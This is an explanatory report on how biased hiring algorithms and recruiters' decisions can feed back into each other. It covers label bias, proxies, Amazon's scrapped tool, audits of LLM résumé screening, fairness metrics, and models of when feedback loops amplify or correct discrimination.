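# Feedback loops between biased hiring algorithms and human decisions, and the limits of debiasing the algorithm

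## What do hiring algorithms do, and what counts as discrimination?

A hiring algorithm is a program that scores, ranks or filters candidates for a job. Some apply fixed rules written by people, while others are statistical models that use records of earlier applicants or employees to estimate how well a new candidate fits. Employers use them largely because vacancies attract more people than recruiters can assess. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of more than 100 candidates per posting. The program usually makes a recommendation, and a recruiter or manager then makes the decision.

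Employers discriminated long before they used software to hire. In a common type of field experiment, researchers send out matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and employers contact applicants with typically Black names less often than those with typically white names. Some advocates hoped that algorithms would be fairer than recruiters, while critics feared that they would automate recruiters' biases. The dispute is hard to settle because algorithms and recruiters both influence hiring decisions, and recruiters' choices can later become training data for the next algorithm.

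### One vacancy, from advertisement to offer

*Key findings*, part of a March 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applicants for 100 apprentice and graduate places.

The process starts with an advertisement. A language model may draft the text, and an advertising platform's software, rather than a recruiter, picks who sees it. People who never see the advertisement are missing from later counts of who applied and who failed. *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which Facebook showed advertisements for science and technology to more men than women.

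Employers and agencies also search for people who have not applied. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. A model there compares the text of a job posting with each CV and shows a recruiter the best matches. The recruiter can work through that list or search a database of more than 180,000 CVs by hand. Either way, the recruiter chooses whom to contact, on average about 23 people per job after viewing about 106 CVs. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender.

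Screening comes next, and software often handles it before any person reads the application. The company may begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country, and the system drops anyone who gives the wrong answer. The remaining applicants complete a questionnaire, play a set of short games, or give written or recorded answers to interview questions. A model turns the responses into a score for skills, personality or "fit", using weights that the recruiter has set. High scorers go forward to a hiring manager. The system may reject an application that scores below a set threshold before a recruiter can review it, according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026).

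A person usually conducts the interview, though software can give them more information. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment that kept the candidates the same and varied only whether recruiters had a report from an AI interview. A manager normally decides on the offer. Tools at this stage check a candidate's background or estimate how likely the candidate is to accept a given salary, and Fabris and colleagues warn that these salary tools can reinforce existing wage gaps. After the hire, employers record performance ratings and length of employment and use these records to improve the tools at the start of the process.

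### How many employers use these tools, and who checks the output

Estimates of how many employers use AI vary widely, mostly because the surveys reach different employers. SHRM, the American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its own research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of organizations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM's earlier surveys, which *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites, put AI use in HR at 26% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The drop from 43% to 39% probably reflects who answered rather than a decline in AI use, since SHRM does not weight its December sample to match employers at large.

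Official statistics suggest lower use. The US Census Bureau's nationally representative survey, which *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) analyzes, found that 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%. In the European Union, 20.0% of businesses used AI in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. Hiring is one of many business functions, so these figures are a rough upper limit for AI use in hiring, though not a strict one, because the Census Bureau also found employees using AI at firms that had not formally adopted it. Large employers adopt AI more often and receive more applications, so an applicant is more likely to encounter an algorithm than the share of firms suggests.

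"AI in recruiting" also includes tasks other than choosing people. In Germany, the Weizenbaum Institute's 2025 survey, *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, found regular use of AI in HR at 18% of the workplaces it reached. The staffing company Randstad (2025) asked firms in Germany that use AI in recruiting what they do with it. About 70% write job advertisements with it and 55% place them, but only 33% analyze CVs or questionnaires with it, 31% make a preselection, and 6% conduct interviews by chatbot. Applicant tracking systems, which store and sort applications and in some cases rank candidates, are more common. In a survey of 1,725 people for *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), about 42% reported using such a system frequently in screening or for all screening tasks.

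None of these figures measures how often a person reads a rejected application. The best recent evidence is qualitative and comes from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. The ICO talked with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their software only supported a manager's decision, but the evidence they provided suggested otherwise. In one case, a tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score but looked at the greens first, read some of the ambers, and glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated even though a person clicked the button. A single hiring round can therefore combine assisted decisions, in which a person weighs the tool's recommendation, for candidates near the top with automated decisions for those at the bottom.

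The employers volunteered, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* states that the exercise was not an audit, so it can't give a rate for the whole economy. The ICO also quotes a poll of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. That figure deserves caution because the pollster, Zinc, sells background checks to employers.

### Three places where inequality can enter

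If a company hires very few women for a job, the cause may be the applicant pool, the algorithm or the person who makes the decision. Peng and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these possible causes.

The candidate pool matters because many occupations already have far more of one gender than the other. In one set of American figures, women made up 3.5% of plumbers and 94% of nannies, so even an unbiased process would hire few female plumbers. Algorithmic bias means that the model rates equally qualified people differently by group. If women are 30% of an equally qualified pool but 15% of the shortlist, the model has introduced the difference. Human bias means that the decision-maker treats equally qualified people differently by group, whatever the model recommended.

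To isolate the human contribution, the researchers showed more than 4,900 participants slates of eight fictional candidates and asked them to rank the best four. They randomly assigned male or female names and pronouns to the biographies, so merit did not differ by gender on average. Any consistent preference for one gender in the rankings therefore came from the participants.

Real hiring pipelines have no such randomization. A group's share may fall between two stages because of bias or because its members differ in some relevant qualification, and we can't tell which from the shares alone. These causes also affect each other. Fabris and colleagues point out that biased early decisions make the pool at later stages unrepresentative, and that current job segregation shapes the experience that future employers look for.

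Economists have two standard accounts of why a decision-maker would discriminate. The older one is prejudice, or taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker set out in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). An employer who dislikes dealing with members of some group acts as if their wage were *w*(1 + *d*) instead of the actual wage *w*, where *d* measures the strength of the dislike. Such an employer will pass over a better candidate for a worse one and give up profit to do it. The dislike may also come from customers or co-workers whom the employer wants to please. Better information about the candidates does not help, since the employer may already know exactly how good they are.

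Statistical discrimination occurs when an employer cannot see a candidate's ability directly and relies partly on beliefs about the candidate's group. It does not require dislike of the group. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the idea in the early 1970s. In a simple version, the employer estimates ability as *r* × (own test score) + (1 − *r*) × (group average), where *r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliable the test is. If *r* is 0.5 and two candidates both score 80, but their groups average 70 and 60, the employer rates the first at 75 and the second at 70. The difference shrinks as the test becomes more reliable and disappears when the test is perfect. The employer may also be wrong about the group averages. A statistical model can do the same calculation without beliefs or feelings if its inputs include group membership or a proxy for it, such as a name or native language.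 Explicitly treating candidates differently by race or sex is called disparate treatment, and US employment law forbids it, as *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) explains.

### Measuring the difference

Whether a shortlist looks discriminatory depends on which applicants one compares. In the invented example below, 100 men and 100 women apply, and a screening tool shortlists 56 of the 200 applicants. The lower three rows count only the applicants who would do the job well if hired.

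| | Men who applied | Men shortlisted | Women who applied | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| Less experienced | 40 | 4 (10%) | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| **All applicants** | **100** | **34 (34%)** | **100** | **22 (22%)** |
| Would do well, experienced | 40 | 28 (70%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Would do well, less experienced | 10 | 2 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
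| **All who would do well** | **50** | **30 (60%)** | **40** | **18 (45%)** |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants who pass a stage, here 34% for men and 22% for women. The *adverse impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, so for women it is 22 / 34, or 0.65. American guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning that the employer risks a claim of disparate impact. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral procedure disadvantages one group more than another. The employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is valid and necessary for the business. Kaya and Bogers stress that 0.8 is a rule of thumb from US practice and may not suit Europe.

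The shortlist does not meet *demographic parity*, which requires equal selection rates, P(shortlisted | woman) = P(shortlisted | man), or a ratio of 1.

*Conditional demographic parity* requires equal rates among people with the same relevant qualifications. If experience is the relevant qualification, the shortlist passes because the rates match at each level of experience, at 50% against 50% and 10% against 10%. Kaya and Bogers chose this measure for their study because it matched what job seekers, recruiters and company representatives had told them in interviews. Its weakness is that the result depends on which qualifications count as relevant. If employers kept women out of the jobs where people gain experience, comparing only people with equal experience hides the effect of that exclusion.

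*Equal opportunity*, which the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, requires equal selection rates among the people who would succeed. The tool fails this test because it shortlists 60% of the capable men and 45% of the capable women. Capable men and women with the same experience have the same chance of being shortlisted, but half of the capable women are in the less experienced group, compared with a fifth of the capable men, and the tool shortlists few people of either sex from that group.

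Suppose the employer now adds 12 less experienced women to the shortlist, six of whom would do the job well. Women's selection rate rises to 34%, which satisfies demographic parity, and 24 of the 40 capable women (60%) are now shortlisted, which satisfies equal opportunity. The shortlist failed both tests before. But it no longer satisfies conditional parity, because 19 of the 70 less experienced women (27%) are shortlisted, against 10% of the less experienced men.

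Professional standards differ in a similar way. The American guidelines start from selection rates, whereas Raghavan and colleagues report that the American Psychological Association's principles for personnel tests explicitly reject the view that fairness requires equal outcomes, and focus on whether a test systematically over- or underrates a group. Equal opportunity also cannot be fully measured in practice, because an employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels, and it means nobody can fill in the lower half of the table for a real vacancy.

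Selection rates also multiply across hiring stages. If women pass a screening tool at 0.85 times the men's rate, and then pass an interview at 0.85 times the men's rate, each stage is above the 0.8 threshold, but women's overall selection rate is about 0.72 times the men's. Testing only the screening tool would miss this overall disparity.

Two claims about such mixed systems need testing. The first is that repeated use can reinforce discrimination through a feedback loop, in which people act on a model's recommendations, their decisions enter the data, and the model is retrained, or fitted again, on that data. The second is that debiasing, which means changing a model's data, training or output to reduce differences between groups, cannot fully remove discrimination while people act on the model's output.

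## How does past discrimination get into a model and back into its data?

A hiring model learns from examples that each combine *features*, such as a degree or years of experience, with a *label*, the past outcome it learns to predict, such as "was contacted", "was hired" or "performed well". The model learns which features went with good outcomes in the past and gives higher scores to new applicants who have them. Past discrimination can enter through the labels, the features or the choice of examples. Language models can also learn associations from general text unrelated to any particular employer.

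### How bias enters the training data

Past discrimination enters a model most directly through labels that record biased decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes an early case at a British medical school, which developed a program to help sort applications. The program learned from old admission files, in which staff had chosen the students. It discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff had apparently done in the years the files covered. The labels correctly recorded whom the school had admitted, but they were a poor measure of who would make a good doctor. This problem, called *label bias*, arises whenever people with the same ability receive different labels because of their group. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which students with equal potential get unequal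 grades.

Some vendors pay people to produce the labels. Aspiring Minds, an assessment company, sells a video-interview tool trained on human graders' scores. In *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) asked participants in the United States and India to rate recorded interviews, and measured the participants' traits, such as numeracy and attitudes to authority and women's rights. They found systematic differences between graders, so a candidate's label can depend partly on who graded the interview. Aspiring Minds supplied the data, and two of its employees are co-authors.

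Performance ratings can be biased too. Fabris and colleagues cite research in which stereotypes about competence lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. Managers may also give higher ratings to employees with whom they have a good personal relationship, which puts minority employees at a disadvantage where few managers come from their group.

Biased labels do more damage when the features reveal which group an applicant belongs to. Deleting names and sex does not prevent this, because other features act as proxies. Voice and appearance reveal sex in a video interview, and the languages on a CV often reveal a migration background. Distance from the workplace can stand in for race in cities with segregated housing. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) mentions an audit of one résumé screener in which the two most favored characteristics were the name Jared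 and having played lacrosse in high school. A model generally learns to give weight to a proxy only if it helps predict the label, so proxies mostly transmit bias that is already in the labels or the examples.

The examples a model learns from can be unrepresentative. At the large American company that Li and colleagues studied, Black and Hispanic people submitted 13% of applications but made up less than 5% of hires. A model trained only on hires would have very few examples from these groups. Its estimates for features that are common in these groups and rare elsewhere, such as a degree from a particular college, would be based on only a few people.

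### Amazon's recruiting tool

Reuters revealed the best-known case of a biased hiring model in Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which relied on five people familiar with the project. In 2014 Amazon began building programs to rate applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men.

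By 2015 Amazon had noticed that its models were not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They favored verbs that are more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but the edits could not guarantee that the models would not rely on other proxies for gender. The company disbanded the team by early 2017.

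The case is good evidence that a model can find proxies for sex without being told anyone's sex. It is weaker evidence about labels, because Dastin does not report which outcome the models predicted. They may have copied recruiters' biased choices or favored résumés that resembled a mostly male pool. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied solely on them, whereas Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Dastin mentions no retraining on the recruiters' reactions, so the story shows how bias gets into a model but does not document a feedback loop.

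### Language models that screen résumés

Amazon's models learned from one company's résumés, but a large language model first learns to predict words in a large collection of general text, in which some occupations appear more often with "he" and others with "she". Its developer then trains it to give useful and acceptable answers, a stage called post-training. An employer can ask the model to assess a résumé without supplying any hiring data. The model's biases depend on both stages of training, and they are not always against the groups that recruiters have tended to disadvantage.

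In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of fictional candidates who differed only in whether their names were typically Black or typically white. They asked each model whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen, using 24,024 pairs and real advertisements for entry-level US jobs. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, advanced candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. A large field experiment with human employers had found a 1.6-point gap within employers. None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference.

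The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models that Gao and colleagues tested favored women, by up to 5.80 points. The other two, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear preference. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and later brought them closer to it. That is plausible, but they did not vary the post-training, and only one of their models predates 2024.

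Other tests also find that recent models often favor women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that David Rozado compared 22 models across 70 professions and found this preference in nearly all of them. But the direction of the bias can change with the question. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but it recommended lower pay for her.

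Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, studied pay in more detail. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated a salary for every version, first in the role of a regular recruiter and then in that of a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for men than for women.

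Part of this gap came from wording, because the male versions described the candidate with adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions with ones such as "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Keita and colleagues found less consistent differences by race.

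*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared scores for résumés with and without names. Adding either a man's or a woman's name led one Gemini model to lower its score for an underqualified candidate and one Claude model to raise its score for a well-qualified candidate. More realistic prompts can produce larger differences. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which added context led to gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favor of Black and female candidates. An audit with a short prompt may therefore understate the gaps a model produces in a working product.

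These experiments hold qualifications constant, which isolates the effect of the name but leaves out proxies and unequal experience that real applications contain. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4 million real applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group by US standards. Differences in qualifications could account for some of this. Still, a language model's preference for Black names in a paired test is weak evidence that Black applicants do well under the screening tools employers actually use.

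### One turn of the loop

A biased model creates a feedback loop only if its output influences the data, people or beliefs that shape its later output. An invented example shows how this can happen.

Suppose an employer has records of 200 past applicants, 100 with a career break and 100 without. The two groups were equally able, but recruiters contacted 30 of the applicants with a break and 50 of those without. Career breaks are more common among women, so a break is partly a proxy for sex. The employer trains a model on these records to predict whom recruiters will contact, then receives 200 new applications, 100 from each group.

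1. The model gives applicants with a break a score of 30% and the others a score of 50%.
2. The software ranks applicants by score, which puts everyone with a break in the bottom half.
3. The recruiter has time to view 100 applications and never opens the bottom half.
4. The recruiter contacts 50 of the people in the top half, and the employer hires some of them.
5. The system records "not contacted" for all 100 applicants with a break. It will never receive a performance rating for any of them.
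6. The employer retrains the model on both rounds. Among applicants with a break, recruiters have now contacted 30 of 200, so the score falls to 15%. Among the others they have contacted 100 of 200, so the score stays at 50%.

The recruiter rejected nobody for having a career break in the second round, but the score gap still grew from 20 to 35 points because the model treated not being seen as evidence that a candidate was weak.

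The result changes if the label is job performance. Suppose the employer has hired only ten people with a career break, and three of them received good ratings. The model estimates a 30% chance of success for this group. If the low score keeps everyone with a break from being hired, no new ratings arrive and the estimate stays at 30%, even if the true figure is 50%. The error persists because the labels are selective, meaning that only people who are hired get rated, but it does not grow as it does when unseen applicants are counted as rejected. In practice, recruiters sometimes look further down a list, which supplies some of the missing examples, and researchers use models of long-run outcomes to study when that is enough to correct the error.

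Selective labels also make the problem hard to detect. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, explain this with bail decisions. A court can observe whether a defendant returns only if the judge releases that person, so the known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants. An employer that checks its model against the performance of its own hires has the same problem, because a model that predicts well for those hires may still predict badly for the applicants it screened out.

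Li and colleagues came closer to a real loop by using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company, where recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés. The researchers trained a model on the applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict who would be hired if interviewed. They then let it choose whom to interview among applicants from 2018 and 2019, retraining it after every 100 applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4.2% of the model's selections, compared with 9.4% of the recruiters', while women made up 41%, compared with 34%. An estimated 32% of the model's selections led to a hire, compared with 10% of the recruiters'.

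The researchers ran this experiment on old records, so they could add an outcome to the training data only if the company had interviewed the person. If the model chose 50 theater majors and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five. The experiment compares the model with recruiters and includes no version of the model without retraining, so it does not show how much of the fall came from retraining. It does show that a model can become better at predicting the company's choices while selecting fewer people from groups that the company rarely hired.

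### What each label lets back in

An employer can train a model on recruiters' choices, hiring decisions or later job performance, and each can introduce a different error.

The *recruiter's choice* is available for every applicant, so no labels are missing. However, a model trained on it learns to imitate the recruiter, including any discrimination. Li and colleagues describe this approach as common. It assumes that every decision was correct, so a good candidate whom the recruiter passed over counts as a bad one.

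Using the *hiring decision* as the label avoids part of this problem if the model learns only from people who had an interview. The label then records whether a candidate got and accepted the job, not whether a recruiter liked the résumé. It still reflects the interviewers' bias and candidates' reasons for turning the job down. If women often decline offers because the company has a poor reputation among them, the model will score women lower. Some developers also count everyone who had no interview as "not hired", which brings back the recruiter's bias.

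*Job performance* is closest to what an employer wants to know, but it is available only for hires and often depends on a manager's opinion. Even an accurate measure can mislead. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, consider records from a university whose campus climate is hostile to women. If the hostility lowers women's results, a model trained on those records will underrate women who would do well elsewhere. People who learned from the same records would probably make the same mistake.

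Performance labels can also produce an error in the opposite direction. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show mathematically that prejudice in hiring can make a model more favorable to the group facing that prejudice. Suppose four white and four Black applicants have identical CVs, and in each group the chances of doing the job well are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The manager learns these chances in interviews, but the data contain only the CVs. The manager hires white applicants with a chance of at least 50% but, out of prejudice, requires at least 70% from Black applicants, so two white applicants and one Black applicant get the job.

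| What the model learns to predict | Score for a white applicant with this CV | Score for a Black applicant with this CV |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the manager hires the applicant | 50% | 25% |
| Performance, learned from hires only | 70% | 80% |
| Performance, with rejected applicants counted as failures | 35% | 20% |
| **True average chance of doing well** | **50%** | **50%** |

The model in the second row favors Black applicants because the only Black hire had to be exceptionally good. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. In their general version, a manager hires when an applicant's expected performance is at least *c* + *τR*, where *c* is the normal standard, *R* is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, and *τ* is the strength of prejudice. As *τ* increases, the average quality of the Black applicants who are hired rises or stays the same, and so does the model's prediction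 for Black applicants. If the model predicts the hiring decision instead, its prediction for them falls or stays the same.

Bias reversal occurs only if the manager has useful information that is missing from the data and the prejudice takes the form of a higher standard. The performance measure must also be free of bias, which is doubtful if the same prejudiced manager writes the appraisals. If the model cannot use race, the result depends on how well the other features reveal it. Rambachan and Roth tested their argument by simulating different degrees of bias in New York police searches, not in hiring records. Their result therefore does not show that performance labels are safe, but it does refute the common belief that a model trained on biased people's decisions must share their bias.

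### Five kinds of feedback loop

Missing labels are only one way a decision can affect a model's later output. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five loops by what the decision changes. They based the classification on dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time, and checked it against 24 papers. Their examples come mostly from lending, college admissions and online recommendations, so all but the last of the hiring examples below are adaptations.

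| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from hiring | Does it need retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the pool | Women hear of many rejections and stop applying | No |
| Individual | A person's real abilities | A rejected graduate misses out on experience and falls behind | No |
| Feature | What the data show about a person | A rejection leads to a gap on the CV, although the person's skills are the same | No |
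| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A new hire with a low score gets less training and then a poor rating | Yes, in most cases |
| Model | Which examples enter the training data | The employer learns about the skills of hires only | Yes |

The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. If an earlier rejection caused an unemployed programmer's skills to decline, a lower score may be accurate. If the skills have not declined and the model marks down the employment gap, the score is wrong. Applicants can also change their behavior to get a better score, for example by learning a new skill, which changes the person, or by adding keywords to a CV, which changes only the features. Pagan and colleagues call such strategic responses *adversarial* feedback loops.

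The outcome loop resembles a self-fulfilling prophecy. In lending, a bank charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it predicts is risky, which makes default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the prediction looks correct. This creates a feedback loop only if someone reuses the outcome, for example to retrain the model or check its accuracy.

The loops can affect different kinds of bias. The sampling and model loops change how well the data represent each group, the feature and outcome loops change how accurately the data measure people, and the individual loop changes the people themselves. A loop can increase bias, but it can also reduce it by bringing in information that corrects an error. The classification shows where to look for feedback, but not how common each loop is in hiring.

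### Feedback without retraining

The first three loops in the table can operate without any change to the model. Austria's public employment service, for example, used an algorithm that gave women, older people and disabled people lower scores for their job prospects, which reduced their access to support programs (Baumann, 2025, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*). If people with less support then take longer to find work, their next assessment will include a longer period of unemployment and may give them an even lower score.

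The effect could be stronger when many employers use the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would predict. Someone whom one biased recruiter rejects may gain experience at another company, but has fewer chances to do so if the same algorithm marks them down everywhere. The study did not follow these applicants' careers, so the later steps of this loop remain a hypothesis.

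Feedback can also pass through the people who make the decisions. A recruiter who sees few women on shortlists may come to believe that few women are qualified and apply that belief even when no algorithm is involved. Early hires can also influence who gets hired later. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) models this mathematically, with new hires who join the hiring committee and rate candidates from their own group more highly. The model is deliberately simple, and nobody ever leaves its committee.

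Keeping recruiters' decisions out of the training data would stop the gap in the career-break example from growing, but it would not help applicants who have stopped applying or who have lost a year of experience.

### How often do employers retrain their tools?

Most vendors and employers do not publish how their models work, and there is no reliable figure for the share of hiring tools that learn from their users' decisions. Li and colleagues write that firms commonly train a model once and then keep using it unchanged, but they give no survey or count to support this, and practice may have changed since. If they are right, the full loop of recommendation, decision and retraining may be less common than discussions of it suggest.

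Recruiters' decisions have shaped training data in a few documented cases. Kaya and Bogers report that the recommender at the Danish job portal Jobindex learned from feedback by candidates whom recruiters had contacted. LinkedIn has used recruiters' attention to candidates in a training objective. Such links make a feedback loop possible, but to show that one exists, a researcher would also need to know whether the model's recommendations influenced the recruiters' decisions and whether the company trained a later version on the results.

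Language models make the question harder to answer. An employer that asks a general-purpose model to score résumés does not change the model by hiring someone, and the developer may replace the model for reasons unrelated to hiring. But the employer can still feed its decisions back by putting descriptions of recent successful hires into the prompt as examples of what to look for, or by changing the weight of each criterion after seeing who got the job. Either step lets past decisions influence later scores without retraining, so a record of when the model was last trained would not reveal that influence.

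## When does the loop make discrimination worse, and when does it correct it?

In the career-break example, the score gap grew when the employer counted unseen applicants as rejected, but stayed the same when the label was job performance. Researchers have mostly used mathematical models to work out when a feedback loop amplifies, preserves or corrects discrimination.

### A firm that learns from its recent hires

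In *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, Baek and Makhdoumi assume that a firm judges applicants more accurately if it has recently hired people from their group. The firm has seen how those people perform, and they can help to assess later applicants. For example, graduates of a college know what a good grade from that college is. Earlier hires help less, because people leave and jobs change. Baek and Makhdoumi also assume that the firm has no prejudice and that every group has the same distribution of skill.

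Each round has five steps:

1. Each applicant has a skill *S*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. The firm sees *S* plus random noise. The variance of the noise, *v*, is high if the firm judges the group poorly.
3. The firm estimates the applicant's skill as (what it saw) / (1 + *v*). This is the formula for statistical discrimination, with *r* = 1/(1 + *v*) and a group average of 0.
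4. The firm hires everyone whose estimated skill is above a bar *τ*, which is higher than the average skill. The share it hires is *p* = 1 − Φ(*τ*√(1 + *v*)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal population below *x*.
5. In the next round, *v* = 1/(*Pp*)^*b*, where *P* is the size of the group and *b* is how strongly hiring improves the firm's judgment.

Noise lowers the hiring rate because it pulls every estimate toward the average. If the firm can hardly tell applicants apart, they all look average, and nobody clears a bar set above that level. If the bar were below average, noise would raise the hiring rate, so the argument applies only to selective jobs.

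Baek and Makhdoumi prove that a group can end up in only two stable states. Either the firm hires a constant positive share of the group's applicants, or the group's hiring rate falls to zero. The outcome depends on whether *v* starts below or above a threshold. If the bar is too high, every group's hiring rate falls to zero wherever *v* starts.

This example applies the model to two groups of equal size that differ only in how well the firm can judge them at the start. With *τ* = 1, *P* = 20 and *b* = 1, the next *v* is 0.05/*p*.

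| Round | Group A: *v* | Group A: share hired | Group B: *v* | Group B: share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 1.69% | 5.00 | 0.72% |
| 2 | 2.95 | 2.34% | 6.99 | 0.24% |
| 3 | 2.13 | 3.83% | 21.3 | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 1.30 | 6.45% | about 42,000 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.55 | 10.7% | keeps growing | 0% |
| 8 | 0.44 | 11.5% | keeps growing | 0% |
| **Long run** | **0.43** | **11.6%** | **no limit** | **0%** |

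The threshold is about 4.04, so groups that started at 4.0 and 4.1 would also end up far apart. In both groups, 15.9% of applicants have a true skill above 1, but the firm never hires that many, even from Group A, because some noise always remains.

Baek and Makhdoumi also simulated a firm that used ordinary machine learning. The firm received 5,000 applicants per round, predicted their skill from ten features, and refit its model each round using only its latest hires. With perfect knowledge, it would have hired 30% of applicants. After 100 rounds, the firm in every run hired either no one or between 20.0% and 25.1% of applicants. A larger initial dataset made continued hiring more likely.

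The simulated collapse depends heavily on the firm discarding its older data and using regularization, a common technique that pulls a model's estimates toward zero when data are scarce. Once the firm hires nobody, all its estimates are zero and it never hires again. The trap disappears if the firm's judgment can't become too poor, for example because what it learns about one group helps it judge another. In the illustration, Group B would recover if *v* could never exceed 4.

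### Small groups and scarce places

Smaller groups do worse in this model because the same hiring rate gives the firm fewer people to learn from. If Group A were three-quarters as large, its long-run hiring rate could be 9.7% instead of 11.6%, but only if *v* started below about 3.09. Since *v* starts at 3.5, the group's hiring rate would fall to zero. If the group were half as large, its hiring rate would fall to zero from any starting point.

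So far the firm hires everyone above a fixed bar, and one group's success does not affect another's. Baek and Makhdoumi also study a firm that fills a fixed number of places with the applicants who have the highest estimates. If places are scarce enough, the group with the lower initial hiring rate eventually gets none, or the smaller group does if both start at the same rate. With more places and similar starting points, the firm keeps hiring from both groups, but at a lower rate from the smaller one.

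More applicants for the same number of places also help the group the firm judges more accurately. The firm raises its cutoff, and few members of the other group clear it because the firm's estimates of them cluster near the average.

### Short, large interventions and long, mild ones

In this model, an intervention has a lasting effect only if it brings *v* below the threshold. Suppose the firm in the illustration wants to help Group B, which starts with *v* = 5 and a normal hiring rate of 0.72%.

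- **A mild program** raises the rate to 1% for 20 rounds. Each round, the next *v* is 0.05/0.01 = 5, so the firm's judgment never improves. When the program ends, the rate drops to 0.72%, then 0.24%, then almost zero.
- **A drastic program** raises the rate to 2% for one round. The next *v* is 2.5, and the firm then hires 3.1% without any program. The rate continues to rise toward 11.6%.

The mild program hires ten times as many people in total but has no lasting effect. Any single-round rate above about 1.24% would have been enough to produce one.

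The firm can also reduce *v* directly, for example by holding more interviews. Baek and Makhdoumi prove that hiring from a disadvantaged group at the same rate as from a group in the positive state is always enough, if the disadvantaged group has a positive state. They note that explicit quotas are often illegal and suggest recruiting more widely to reach equal rates.

The advantage of short, drastic programs depends on how quickly the firm forgets. If old data stay useful forever, the firm learns as much from 100 hires in one round as from one hire in each of 100 rounds. Baek and Makhdoumi also consider a firm that forgets gradually, so that each new *v* is a weighted average of the old value and the value implied by recent hiring. The threshold stays the same, but one round may no longer be enough to cross it. If the recent value has a weight of one tenth, even hiring every applicant can't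 bring *v* from 5 to below 4.5 in one round, and the drastic program would have to last at least three rounds.

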